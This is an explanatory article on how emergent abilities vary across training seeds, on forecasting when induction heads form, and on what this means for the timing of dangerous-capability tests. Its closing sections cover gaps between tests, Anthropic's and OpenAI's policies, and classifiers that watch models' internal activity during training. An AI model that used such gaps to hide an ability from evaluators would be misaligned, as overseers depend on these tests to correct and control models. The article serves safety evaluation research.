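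When practice questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about that level or higher. A model three times as large had no failures even at 10%.

The clusters were also visible in the models' loss on MMLU, sometimes where they were not visible in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values is from the closest distribution with a single peak, to the MMLU loss and got a p-value below 0.001 for the 10% mixture. The distribution of the models' ordinary training loss had one smooth peak.

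These clusters differ mostly in whether the models follow the answer format. Models near zero failed to give a valid letter at all, so a score of 25% shows only that a model has learned to choose a letter. The models shared nearly all their starting weights, so the experiment can't show how much 80 complete training runs would differ.

A third experiment raises a bigger problem for inferring what a network has learned from its training data. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, one based on English grammar and the other on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules give different answers. Among six-layer models trained with the same examples and settings, most followed the grammatical rule every time, but some always followed the word-order rule.

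### What this does to the metric dispute

These results count against both sides of the dispute over whether emergence is real. The gap between successful and failed runs remains on a continuous metric, contrary to what Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would suggest. Some small models have the ability and some larger ones don't, which doesn't fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence.

The sceptics are partly right, because the average over many seeds does change fairly smoothly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* concludes, in its plain-language summary for ICML, that nobody should rely on a single model to judge what models of a given size can do.

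But the study looked at finished models, so it can't show whether abilities emerge suddenly during training. A network in the high cluster may have got there within a hundred steps or over half the run. Two clusters can also appear if every run would eventually learn the skill quickly, but at widely different times, because stopping all the runs at the same step leaves some before the change and others after it. This is less likely for the addition networks, which Zhao and colleagues trained until they converged on the training data, than for the smaller Qwen models, which went through their data only twice.

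### Fifty Pythia runs

The best evidence on how real pretraining runs vary between seeds comes from PolyPythias (van der Wal et al.), a collection of ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the starting weights and how documents are shuffled into batches, so the collection can't show which of the two matters more.

Average scores on multiple-choice tests were much the same across seeds, except in the two runs of the 410-million-parameter model whose loss spiked suddenly. The timing of the broad phases in the weights was also fairly stable in the smaller models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the four boundaries between phases came at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, and each typically varied by 700 to 3,500 steps. Timing varied much more in the largest model, where the first boundary came at step 18,000 on average,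 with a spread of 22,600 steps, even excluding the two runs with loss spikes.

Individual answers varied more than average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how often two runs chose the same answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. They suspect the early peak arises because all the models begin by choosing the same wrong answers. Two finished runs can therefore have the same accuracy but get different questions right.

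Baherwani and colleagues found onsets scattered across training in Pythia runs of the same sizes, partly because they tested one prompt at a time, while van der Wal and colleagues averaged over whole benchmarks. If each question's onset varies independently by 20,000 steps between runs, the average onset over 400 questions varies by only 1,000. A benchmark can therefore have a stable learning curve even if the timing of each narrow ability within it is largely random.

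Across seeds, the models also shifted suddenly towards preferring male words at about the same time as they began to learn gender agreement, between steps 100 and 1,000. Repeated runs can show that two changes reliably coincide, but not that they share a cause.

Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict the final performance of each of the ten largest models from how long its weights spent in each phase. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.99), but it used the times in five phases to predict only ten runs, two of which did far worse than the rest. Those two runs had entered an unusual sequence of phases long before their scores dropped. Yet reliable predictions from partial runs required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is so late that forecasting has little advantage over waiting for the run to finish.

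### Predicting the onset from the settings

A more useful forecast would give the onset of a particular ability before it happens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, do this for induction heads before training even begins. They trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens with different batch sizes and context sizes (the number of tokens in each training sequence), and dated the onset by the first bend in the curve of the strongest head's attention to the token it should copy. The results fitted a simple formula:

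steps to onset = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the context size, and T is a constant of about 574,000. Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each step gives the onset in tokens:

tokens to onset = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Larger batches make induction heads form in fewer steps but after more tokens. With a batch eight times as large, they form in 54% fewer steps but need 3.7 times as many tokens. If two runs use different batch sizes, which one forms induction heads earlier can therefore depend on whether the horizontal axis shows steps or tokens.

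The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier. Both results could hold if the heads form at about the same time in models of all sizes, but smaller models then take longer to use them reliably on a given prompt.

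Although the correlation is high across a wide range of settings, the formula can still be off by a sizeable amount in any one case. For Pythia, which uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives an onset at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports separate measurements on five Pythia models, with almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at about 2.1 billion. The formula's estimate is therefore somewhat early, but roughly right.

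The training text also matters. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads didn't form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, probably because such short passages contain too few repeated pairs of words. More repetition made the heads stronger but didn't significantly change when they began to form.

The formula gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings. That may be good enough for planning, since Aoyama and colleagues found little variation when they repeated six of their settings with two more seeds each. To predict which of two runs with the same settings will develop induction heads first, researchers need a measurement from within each run.

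### Predicting the onset in a particular run

Howe looked within the induction circuit itself for a measurement that could forecast induction. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the circuit begins with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. If that head has to form first, its appearance should be an early sign of induction.

To test this, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe considered induction to have emerged when repetition lowered a network's loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The warning signal was the first time any first-layer head's average attention to the previous token reached 0.10.

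The signal came before induction in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to onset. Runs with an earlier signal also tended to develop induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Comparing steps across runs would have hidden the fact that the signal comes first, because the early head in the slowest run formed at roughly step 6,400, after induction had emerged in the fastest run.

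Howe compared this with a rule that warns when the training loss falls below a certain level, choosing the best level with hindsight. The loss rule ranked the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977, but its median notice was only 50 steps, so in effect it detected the transition as it was starting. A high correlation is therefore not enough to make something a forecast, and Howe argues that researchers should always report the amount of notice alongside the correlation. The first slight improvement in copying did not help predict the transition's timing (correlation −0.03).

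Howe then fixed the rule in advance and scored new runs once. The first 15 seeds set the forecast range, which was 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal. Howe also trained networks that couldn't develop induction, because their data had no repetition or because they had only one layer, to see whether the signal would appear anyway:

| Test | Onsets within the forecast range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
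| The other 15 seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 | None in 15 networks |
| Wider network and less repetition | 10 of 10 | None in 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | None in 3 |

Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. In the earlier languages, attending to the previous token was useful only for copying repeated passages. In the new one, the previous token also helped predict the next word directly, so training favored forming the early head even in networks that couldn't go on to develop induction. The signal gave a false alarm in all ten of those networks.

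Howe fixed this with a rule that gives a warning only when the early head and the first slight improvement in copying are both present at the same test. In the new language, the rule gave no false alarms in ten networks and put the ten successful runs in the right order, warning a median of 1,900 steps in advance. Neither signal was reliable alone, because the early head could form for another reason and slight improvements in copying sometimes went away.

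The delay of 975 steps also depended on the settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the signal came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to onset, with a median of 0.843. Onset therefore typically came at about 1.19 times the step of the signal, and always between 1.11 and 1.36 times. Howe tested this range on five new runs with another learning rate, and all five onsets fell inside it.

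This rule works for more settings but is less precise. In the original 30 runs, a typical signal at step 5,500 would lead to a forecast of onset between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. That range is 1,400 steps wide, while the onsets of all 30 runs span only 1,750 steps. Someone who already knew when induction usually emerges with those settings would learn little from the range, though the central estimate could still help.

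The tests are also small. Howe counts no false alarms in 33 networks with the appropriate signal, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. All the forecasts concern one ability in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. The early head also appears before induction in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, but there are too few checkpoints to test the timing.

In a separate part of the work, on grokking, Howe found that forecasting methods that seemed to work on some runs failed on others, a problem that would matter more for large models. A rule that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice on ordinary runs, with few false alarms. It stopped giving useful notice when Howe changed the training method, because the measurements that had prevented false alarms no longer behaved the same way. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice but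 failed on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to training.

The main obstacle is that Howe's method requires already knowing a component that forms early. Researchers had worked out the circuit for induction, but nobody knows what forms first for most abilities that worry evaluators. Developers of the largest models also usually have only one run to learn from.

### What can happen between two tests

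Without a reliable forecast, evaluators must test often enough to catch when an ability emerges. In OLMo 2, Howe found that the early head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the model couldn't yet copy. The model could copy by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens. Those two checkpoints show the order of the changes, but they only narrow down when copying began to a range of 20 billion tokens. Abilities can also weaken between tests. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, lost much of its induction late in training.

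*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, quotes a rule in Anthropic's original safety policy that required the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and every three months. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with improvements in training methods.

Howe's results suggest that testing a model only each time its training compute has grown fourfold would usually miss a warning sign. If the sign appears at 0.84 of the time to onset, and compute grows in proportion to training steps, there is only about a one-in-eight chance that a test falls between the sign and the onset. The last test before the end of a run could also come as early as a quarter of the way through.

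In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that one round had finished three days late and that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. This concern is reasonable because a hurried test can miss an ability that is already there. The company also acknowledged that it couldn't confidently predict, with its methods, what a model would be able to do after a sixfold increase in scale. It considered the risk small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary.

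Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, emphasizes published Risk Reports and arguments that a model is safe. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training processes that depart from its published principles.

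OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but it commits more firmly to a set of evaluations before deployment. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Events in August 2026 drew more attention to the training period. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of tests on the then-unreleased Astra, the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, and said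 it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Smaller runs are a sensible precaution, but Zhao and colleagues' results show that they are weak evidence. If an ability has a 10% chance of emerging in each small run, there is a 59% chance that it will emerge in none of five, and the large run may still have it.

OpenAI has yet to turn these measures into a settled procedure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, and introducing safeguards earlier in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this. Its November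 outline, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists sandboxing under research and alignment testing under internal deployment.

Since August, OpenAI has also used classifiers to monitor the internal activity of its more capable models at every token they generate while training on reinforcement learning tasks that involve tools. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. This removes the gap between tests for behaviour that occurs during those tasks, but an evaluator would still have to test a checkpoint directly to find an ability that the tasks never call for.
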